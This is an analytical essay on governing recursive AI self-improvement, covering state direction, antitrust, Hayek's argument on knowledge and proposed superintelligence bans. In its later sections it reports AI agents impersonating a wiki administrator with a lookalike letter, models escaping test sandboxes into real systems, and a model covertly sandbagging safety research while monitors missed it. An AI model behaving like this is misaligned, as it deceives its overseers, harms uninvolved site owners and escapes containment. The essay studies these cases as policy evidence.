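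*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill's earlier discussion draft also contained a disputed provision that would override state laws on how developers build models. The provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. Amodei would let states go further than the federal rules in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the regulations.

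### Building powers now and using them later

Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI propose "radical optionality" for governments that do not yet know whether they will need strong powers. As Clark describes it in *Import AI 456*, a government would avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authorities it might need in a crisis. The researchers think the stakes justify spending an extraordinary amount of money and political capital on these preparations.

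Much of the work is ordinary administration. Governments would hire technical staff, protect whistleblowers, help companies secure their models and pay for independent testing. They could also adopt "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. For instance, a legislature could pass the 90-day wait today but have it begin only once AI systems did a certain share of a company's research. The rule would place little burden on companies if that never happened, and legislators would not have to agree now on when it will.

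Powers held in reserve can still be abused. The researchers answer that their measures are too modest to be easily abused, and they advise against a massive expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. Clark supports the proposal but is less sure, pointing out that a motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. Flexible rules could also weaken democratic legitimacy, since they might require letting agencies make some rules without public comment.

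### Open global investment

Limits on development do not determine who owns the companies. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model he calls open global investment, in which companies would develop AGI under rules made by their host government and people anywhere could buy shares in them. Bostrom regards this as an improved version of the status quo and offers it for comparison with other models, without claiming great confidence in it.

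Bostrom prefers open investment to nationalization partly because of what it would offer people in other countries. A national project would belong to one state, and foreigners would have to rely on that state's generosity. With open investment, they could own part of the project, which would give them a claim on the profits and give their governments less reason to sabotage it or race against it. The model also relies on company law and property rights, which courts have applied for generations, while a national or international project would have to invent many of its rules quickly.

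The model is better at sharing wealth than at controlling the speed of development. Shareholders usually want a company to grow, so any restraint would have to come from the regulator. People without savings could not buy shares, so they would depend on taxes or transfers for their part of the gains. Foreign owners would also have to trust the host government to respect their property once the companies became enormously powerful. Bostrom's comparison with nationalization still holds despite these objections, because a legal claim is worth more than none, even if a government might violate it.

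### Would limits protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect Amodei wants rules that would help his own company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that acting on his fears would conveniently crush his competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the dangers of a commercial race but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors that it saw a $30 trillion market.

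President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The effect depends on how Congress writes the rules. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small developer could continue without paying for audits or waiting. Developers behind the leader could also catch up while it waited. Overtaking the leader would be harder, because a newcomer would have to pay the full cost of compliance once it reached the frontier, with less revenue than the leader. Public funding for testing would reduce that disadvantage.

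Rules written in private are a more immediate threat to small companies. In August the government met the largest AI companies at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Companies that help write unpublished rules have an advantage over those that have to guess at them, even if the rules are fair.

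A government might also abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, as Chan and colleagues warn. Published thresholds that apply equally to all frontier developers, written reasons for each extension and a right of appeal would make this harder to hide. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's broader argument that institutions such as the courts can decentralize power. However, a favoured rival could build a large lead while a judge considered an appeal.

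### Antitrust law

Amodei's second step, in which companies coordinate their pace, may break the law. US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit output, even when their motives are good. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support, possibly an antitrust waiver for safety talks.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the public support of the companies' leaders for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, since each company is free to slow down on its own and to say so. But the most useful coordination on pacing would set specific dates and capability limits, which would make it much easier to attack in court than a few posts supporting a slowdown.

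The White House's involvement may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six signatories of September's voluntary accord with President Trump are to meet regularly to set standards. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, a 1940 price-fixing case, that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity.

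A law avoids most of this antitrust problem. If Congress orders every frontier developer to wait 90 days, the companies do not have to make an agreement with one another. The problem is therefore a reason to prefer public limits to private ones, although it could delay voluntary measures while Congress debates. In the meantime, regulators could issue guidance on which safety discussions companies may hold.

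### Choosing the standard

Officials may not know what to require. Pachocki, whose company builds the newest systems, says it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable they are. Officials could set a threshold so low that it delays useful products for little benefit, or so high that it never takes effect.

Companies could also comply with the rules on paper without serving their purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate policy of its own. He also reports that evaluators inside the leading companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their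 intellectual property.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues and paperwork. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. However, the products of those industries usually change more slowly than AI models do.

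One way to keep up would be to involve people from the industry more closely in making the rules. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), Amodei has endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA can draw on brokers' expertise, but an AI version would depend on the companies it was meant to restrain, so the government would need its own experts to supervise it. Proponents of radical optionality reach the same conclusion about private auditors. They would also let a regulator set a broad goal, such as reducing a particular risk, and leave companies to work out how to meet it.

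Officials need the least knowledge to enforce a fixed wait, because they only have to track the time and roughly test whether a model is much more capable than the last. If they instead lifted a limit once there was evidence of safety, they would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and neither Amodei nor Pachocki has yet proposed a number.

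## The case against state direction

A regulator that sets a safety threshold has to judge a technology that even its makers find hard to assess. Opponents of state direction argue that the same difficulty extends to choosing between lines of research, because nobody can know in advance which will turn out well. A government that makes these choices will often choose badly, they say, and officials may abuse the powers they need to make them. Opponents would rely instead on competition between developers, laws that apply to every business, and society's gradual adaptation.

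### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this argument its classic form when many of his colleagues believed that governments could plan whole economies. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) begins with the textbook version of the problem. If one mind knew what everybody wanted, what resources existed and what each could produce, finding the best plan would be pure calculation. In the best plan, any two resources trade off against each other at the same rate in all their uses. Suppose that under some plan one factory could replace a tonne of tin with two tonnes of copper without losing output, while another would need three. Both would be better off if the first gave the second a tonne of tin for two and a half tonnes of copper, so that plan was not the best.

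Hayek argued that nobody has all the facts needed to direct an economy. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Officials cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, which matters because Hayek thought economic problems arise only when something changes.

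Prices let people act on facts they do not know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economize. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes of those substitutes, though hardly anyone involved has heard about the mine. In Hayek's account, everyone plans, and the dispute is over who should do the planning. He contrasted planning by a single authority with planning by many separate people, and described planning by organized industries as a halfway house between the two, which he equated with monopoly.

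### Choosing research directions

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge better than anyone else, though somebody would still have to choose them. A committee of leading AI researchers could read every published paper and might well know more science than any single company.

Papers leave out much of what decides whether a project succeeds. A researcher who has watched many training runs fail knows which early results to distrust, but companies rarely publish those failures. Anthropic's models seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already strong, which is some evidence that good judgement about what to try next is hard to learn from written records.

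Directing research is difficult because nobody yet knows what an untried idea is worth. Suppose experts favour an approach with a 50% chance of success, while four independent teams each try something with a 25% chance. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. A government could fund all four teams, but it could also cancel all four because of one mistaken belief. With many investors, a researcher whom one turns down can try another.

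The 68% figure holds only if the teams fail for unrelated reasons, but the leading AI companies all build broadly similar models. Chessen and Martell's proposal to spend public money on alternatives would add variety that competition has not produced so far.

Hayek's argument also fits the AI industry less well than the tin market. Managers inside a frontier company decide which team gets compute, much as a planning board would. With only a few such companies, the industry is closer to what Hayek called the halfway house between central planning and competition than to thousands of separate tin users. His reasoning therefore supports having many developers more clearly than it supports leaving the present few alone. It is also a stronger argument against the state choosing research paths than against the state limiting the speed of research. An official can enforce a 90-day wait without knowing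 which path is best, although nobody will be able to count the discoveries it delayed.

### The computer as planner

Hayek's opponents have long replied that better computers would solve the problem. The Polish economist Oskar Lange made the best-known version of this reply in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). Thirty years earlier, Hayek and Lionel Robbins had argued that planners could never solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. Lange had answered that planners could find the solution by trial and error, starting with arbitrary prices, then raising each price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. By 1967 he thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow and prone to booms and slumps, and that might never settle.

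Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still need real consumers to confirm their forecasts. His most relevant point for research is that present prices reflect present conditions, which long-term investment changes. People wanted television sets only after there was a television industry. Similarly, no market price exists for a medicine that a future AI system might design.

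Lange's solution was mathematical programming. In its simplest form, planners choose activity levels *x* to maximize the total value *c·x*, subject to *Ax ≤ b*. *c* is the value of a unit of each activity, *b* is the stock of each resource, and *A* records how much of each resource a unit of each activity uses. The calculation also yields "shadow prices", the value of an extra unit of each resource under the plan.

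An engineer can measure the entries in *A* for a steelworks, but nobody knows *A* or *c* for an untried research programme, and people do the research partly to find out. A faster computer solves the equations sooner but does not supply the missing numbers.

Later advocates of planning have mostly followed Lange in focusing on computation. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, address whether planners could solve millions of equations. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) treats computation as settled even among opponents of planning, and proposes using machine learning to forecast demand where consumption patterns change fairly slowly. Recursive self-improvement is close to the opposite case, because the technology changes with every round.

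Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give a better reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, because they address the knowledge itself. They argue that powerful AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and can process far more of it at once. An AI system that followed every experiment and conversation in a laboratory might pass on to headquarters much of what only the researchers used to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power.

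This weakens Hayek's case, but it helps company headquarters at least as much as ministries. A frontier developer has its own experimental records and its newest model, while a government planner would probably work with an older model and whatever records the company handed over. Automation also adds to what a planner must know, since thousands of AI agents running experiments produce new results every day.

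Recent tests do not settle the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a central planner with arrangements that have several centres of decision, but the task is to allocate resources with fixed technical coefficients. The paper acknowledges that the arrangements have not yet been compared on a common problem of discovery, which matters most for research. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) translates arguments of this kind into formal logic, but it covers only human policymakers and excludes any being without their limits, such as a deity. Hayek's argument might not apply to a superintelligent planner either, but whether any official still controlled such a planner would then be a greater concern than whether it could do the calculations.

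### Thierer on ownership and partnerships

Even a well-informed government might use its knowledge badly. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case in June 2026 in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He opposes nationalization and milder measures such as equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that all of them would have officials decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and he doubts that a bureaucracy would have given them a chance.

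Thierer expects firms under such a system to spend their effort pleasing politicians. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to deal with its problems, concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use it to influence what its models write. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* raises the same worry about a government that part-owns the companies shaping what Americans read and believe.

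Thierer also thinks that government control would make the United States less competitive by discouraging the private investment that put it ahead. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, he adds that the leading AI laboratories are not yet profitable. If the market collapsed, a company with the government as a shareholder might expect taxpayers to rescue it.

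Some people who want stronger public control also dislike government equity stakes. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, has held large stakes in oil companies without apparently making them greener. From the other side of the debate, David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

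This is good evidence against letting officials choose products and protect favoured firms, but the airline case is weaker evidence against safety rules. Congress abolished the controls on routes and fares, while the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft and grounding unsafe ones, and competition still flourished. Thierer prefers "generally applicable regulations" to ownership, though he also objects to licensing and extensive review. A rule that applied equally to every frontier developer would avoid much of the favouritism he describes, but it would probably require some of the review he objects to.

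### Ball on banning AI-assisted research

Dean Ball's essay "Iron Makes Iron" (Hyperdimensional, November 2026) is about prohibition more than ownership. He sees no reason to treat recursion as sinister in itself, since ordinary technologies such as iron also went through a weak form of it. He compares the fear of recursion to a shift he sees in the climate movement, from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

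Ball argues that a ban on using AI in AI research would sacrifice large benefits to avoid risks that come from the same abilities. Software that designs dangerous chemicals can also design new materials, and the biology that might help an attacker is essential to the medical advances he expects soon. He also argues that the software flaws AI systems find already exist, and that hostile governments may already know about them. That is true, but a flaw known to one intelligence agency becomes much more dangerous when thousands of people can easily find it before anyone repairs it.

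His point about safety work is harder to answer. Every frontier company uses AI to monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour, strengthen its computer security and do research on alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). A broad ban would stop much of this work while leaving today's imperfect models in use. An exemption for safety research would help but would be hard to police.

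Ball still supports some government regulation. He would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators to their development teams, maintain strong security, publish their safety practices and undergo audits of whether they follow them. He would also require them to disclose worrying incidents, including those that caused no damage. In February, he had written in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI research was being automated almost entirely out of public view, and that this was important enough to justify targeted policy.

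Ball is reluctant to go further because he worries about regulating too early. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said he feared that we would "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future that people wanted to avoid. According to a summary by his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Ball opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but supports its successor, SB 53. He also prefers rules for particular companies to rules triggered by the amount of compute used in training, because he expects compute thresholds to become outdated.

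The comparison with iron is a good argument against a ban on all AI-assisted research, but it is less reassuring about speed. Ironworking improved over centuries, which gave people time to adjust, while AI development at Anthropic sped up sharply within about a year. Smiths also kept making the decisions themselves, whereas AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision.

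### Institutions and resilience

Faster research may matter less than either side assumes if hospitals, firms and courts take years to absorb its results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organizations change will determine how fast AI affects society.

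Kapoor and colleagues think AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years make the same mistake as many critics who want to slow AI down. Both groups assume that model capability determines everything else. In medicine, for example, clinical trials would stay slow even if AI found drugs sooner, so Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether computer simulation could replace part of a trial and which institutions would have to change first. They criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, but accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

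Their evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from long, open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This counts against the idea that AI can already run a research programme by itself, but it is compatible with AI greatly speeding up research that people direct, which METR found at Anthropic.

Kapoor and colleagues regard resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think safety cannot depend only on aligning models or limiting who has them. A hospital that can treat patients without its network is safer from cyberattacks, whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI. Officials can pay for backup systems without knowing which line of AI research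 is most promising.

However, slow institutions hold back attackers much less than they hold back doctors. Someone with a program that breaks into computers can use it the same day, while defences take time to build, so resilience must partly keep pace with the research it is meant to make less dangerous. Resilience also needs the state, because private companies have little reason to maintain things like a stockpile of medical supplies, which earns almost nothing in an ordinary year.

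### The Trump administration's reasons

The US government has reached a similar conclusion about limits, for mostly different reasons. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also dismissed the dangers, saying that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax" that month.

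Trump has also argued that companies will behave well out of self-interest because an accident could ruin them. Common Dreams reports that he predicted they would police each other, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers. September's voluntary accord follows this reasoning. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". To deal with misconduct, the administration points to existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how liability law applies to them.

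The administration's other reason is that rules slow innovation. A December 2025 executive order sought to restrict state AI laws on the grounds that companies must be free to innovate without burdensome regulation (Excélsior, *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*). Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on such laws. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he opposed any regulation that would "control and stifle" superintelligence. Reports differ on whether he rejected "robust" regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*) or "globalist" regulation (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

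Trump's position has moved a little. He earlier wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a stance that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" and would work with the Democrats on safeguards, provided the rules did not put the United States behind China.

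Johnson's remark is the closest of these reasons to Hayek's position, but the administration does not hold that position consistently. It has restricted who may use American chips and considered taking shares in AI companies. Trump also wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which would leave the judgement to one person.

### Accelerationism

Accelerationists object to restraint for philosophical reasons but disagree completely about planning. The British philosopher Nick Land argues in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that capitalism and technology form a feedback loop in which each advance speeds up the next. This leaves less and less time to decide how to respond, so he thinks politics cannot steer the process. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, writing from the left in *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*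 (2013), accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, by which they mean progress that people navigate. They think capitalism holds back technological development and want society to plan it. One of their models is Cybersyn, a network that Chile's government built in the early 1970s to help manage nationalized industry.

Land describes a real pressure, since companies already find human review too slow for the code their models write. But his conclusion that nobody can steer the process is too strong. Anthropic postponed part of a training run, and American export controls have affected where companies can use advanced chips, though these are small interventions. Williams and Srnicek face Hayek's question about where planners would get their knowledge, and better computers would only partly solve that problem.

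### Harms that fall on outsiders or cannot be undone

Competition corrects mistakes when the people who make them suffer the losses and survive to do better. In several incidents, people outside the AI companies suffered the losses instead. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They imitated an administrator's account by replacing one letter of the name with a near-identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the incident became public. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal. The owners of these sites had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and OpenAI had no price signal showing how much it was harming them.

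Hayek recognized this kind of failure. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which Thierer invokes against AI nationalization, he wrote that prices do not work where a factory's smoke harms people other than its owner, and that society then needs some substitute for them. Liability law is one substitute, but a victim can sue only after finding out who caused the damage, which is a good argument for the compulsory disclosure that Ball supports.

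Liability also stops being an adequate deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking, and a risky project has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so their own expected loss is at most $14 billion. If the project would otherwise add $20 billion to the company's value, the owners can expect to gain from it even though everyone else can expect to lose. Trump is right that the companies have a lot at stake, but others could lose more than the companies would.

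Compensation is no remedy for a harm that nobody can undo, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, and there may be no later round in which a more careful competitor wins. Opponents of limits can fairly reply that delay also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for cures, and that temporary rules often become permanent. But a legislature can repeal a bad rule and recover most of the future benefits, whereas after a loss of control there might be no legislature able to correct the mistake.

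Someone who rejects every limit has to believe that such a loss is extremely unlikely or that no law could make it less likely. Trump asserts, without giving evidence, that it is extremely unlikely. Ball makes neither claim. He thinks no amount of technological progress is worth giving up practical human control of AI companies, and he supports laws to enforce that control worldwide. Because he wants people to remain in charge "in actual fact" as well as in name, an inspector would have to establish who really makes the decisions in a laboratory where AI does most of the work.

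## The case for forbidding it

Ball would let AI do a growing share of AI research as long as people really remained in charge. Prohibitionists doubt that anyone could stay in charge once AI planned and built its own successors, so they want states to forbid strong recursion before a company achieves it. Most of them would also ban superintelligence, whether people or AI designed it. By September 2026, bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban it, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

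### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for over two decades, argued for prohibition at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They oppose superintelligence however people build it. For strong recursion, with a premise about governments added, the argument is:

1. Nobody can yet confirm that an advanced AI system is aligned.
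2. If such a system designs its successor, its flaws may pass to the successor and grow.
3. A government can command an AI system only through the system's developer, whose own control is incomplete.
4. People might never regain control of a system much more capable than they are.

If all four are true, nobody could reliably steer strong recursion once it had begun, so states should not let it begin.

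For the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Engineers understand the procedure, but they mostly cannot tell from the numbers what goals the system has, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Tests on weak systems don't resolve this problem, because a weak system has never been in a position to defeat its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the first system that could do so to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve for repairs after launch.

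On the second premise, Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They add that people who do less of the research may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

Whether flaws would grow depends on how well checks keep up with capability. Suppose a flaw can do *a* times as much harm in each new system as in the last, and checks remove a share *f* of that harm before the new system takes over. After *n* generations, the possible harm is [*a*(1 − *f*)]ⁿ times its starting level. If the harm would double with each generation without checks, and checks remove 60% of it each time, about 11% of the original harm remains after ten generations. If checks remove only 40%, the harm grows about sixfold. Nobody has measured *a* or *f*, and real harm may not change at such a steady rate. Prohibitionists expect *f* to fall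 as people understand less of each new system, while their opponents hope that AI will improve the checks too.

The third premise matters most for state control. A president can order a company to stop, and its managers can agree, but the order achieves nothing unless the company can find and halt every copy of the system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders called it "irresponsible" to let company leaders build more advanced products if they acknowledged losing control of their current ones.

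People can accept the argument even if they disagree about how great the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, while Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Scholz and Cerón Uribe both endorsed a ban, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

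The first premise is about present knowledge, so it supports a permanent ban less well than one that lasts until someone can confirm alignment. If only strong recursion were banned, people might also still build a dangerous superintelligence without it, though probably more slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt to prevent that. They suggest that an international authority should monitor any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and that states should outlaw the publication of research into more efficient methods.

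### How much control developers have

In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from the test environments of outside evaluators and got into the real systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access.

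OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, so the hacking doesn't show that they had any lasting aim of escaping or gaining power. Sanders's office quotes one of their messages, "We should obey collective", but a model trained on human writing can produce such a line without any lasting loyalty to other agents. The incident is much better evidence that containment failed and that OpenAI was slow to notice. It took OpenAI two weeks, which is as long as Anthropic now waits before using a new model to improve later ones. If a similar breach began on the first day of that wait, Anthropic might not discover it until the wait ended.

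OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) supports the third premise more directly. It reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research into greater capabilities in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

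The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. So this was probably not a plot against safety research. But the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during training, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause. A company that relied on such a model to make its successor safe could get worse safety work than it realised, at a stage when people were checking less of it.

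In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version leaves out also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

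This is reassuring about the summer of 2026, but METR's judgement rests mainly on limits that recursive self-improvement is meant to remove. The review therefore supports the case for prohibition, even though its assessment of present risk matches Anthropic's. It shows that nobody has good grounds for ruling out misalignment in the next models, though not that they will be misaligned.

Sanders's office points out that Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office complained on 3 September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Anthropic has since postponed a stage of training, but only by weeks.

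### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that same day. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

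Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing two kinds of system. The first exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

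The pause would start immediately and apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. People could apparently keep using systems already on the market. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that favored AI could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

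After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. The department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

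People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, or be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

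The bill was still in committee in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original supporters, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". If Congress passed it, President Trump would probably veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

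### Khanna's temporary ban

On 28 September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a different ban. Common Dreams reports that it would apply to recursive AI, meaning AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. The ban would last until the federal government created proper safeguards.

Khanna would also create a new agency, but he would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and have them report directly to the agency. He would impose criminal penalties on developers who disable safeguards, shutdown switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. An inspector can check whether someone has disabled logging much more easily than whether a model outperforms people in most domains.

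Sanders and Casar focus on what a system can do and would stop nearly all frontier development in the meantime. Khanna's ban targets how companies make their systems, so it is closer to the argument about strong recursion. It might let a company keep using AI as a research assistant, depending on how the final text defines human input.

### What the definitions would catch

Today's models already have some of the abilities these proposals mention. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar that day, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone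 could easily modify to do so. If Brockman was right, that definition might have covered Astra.

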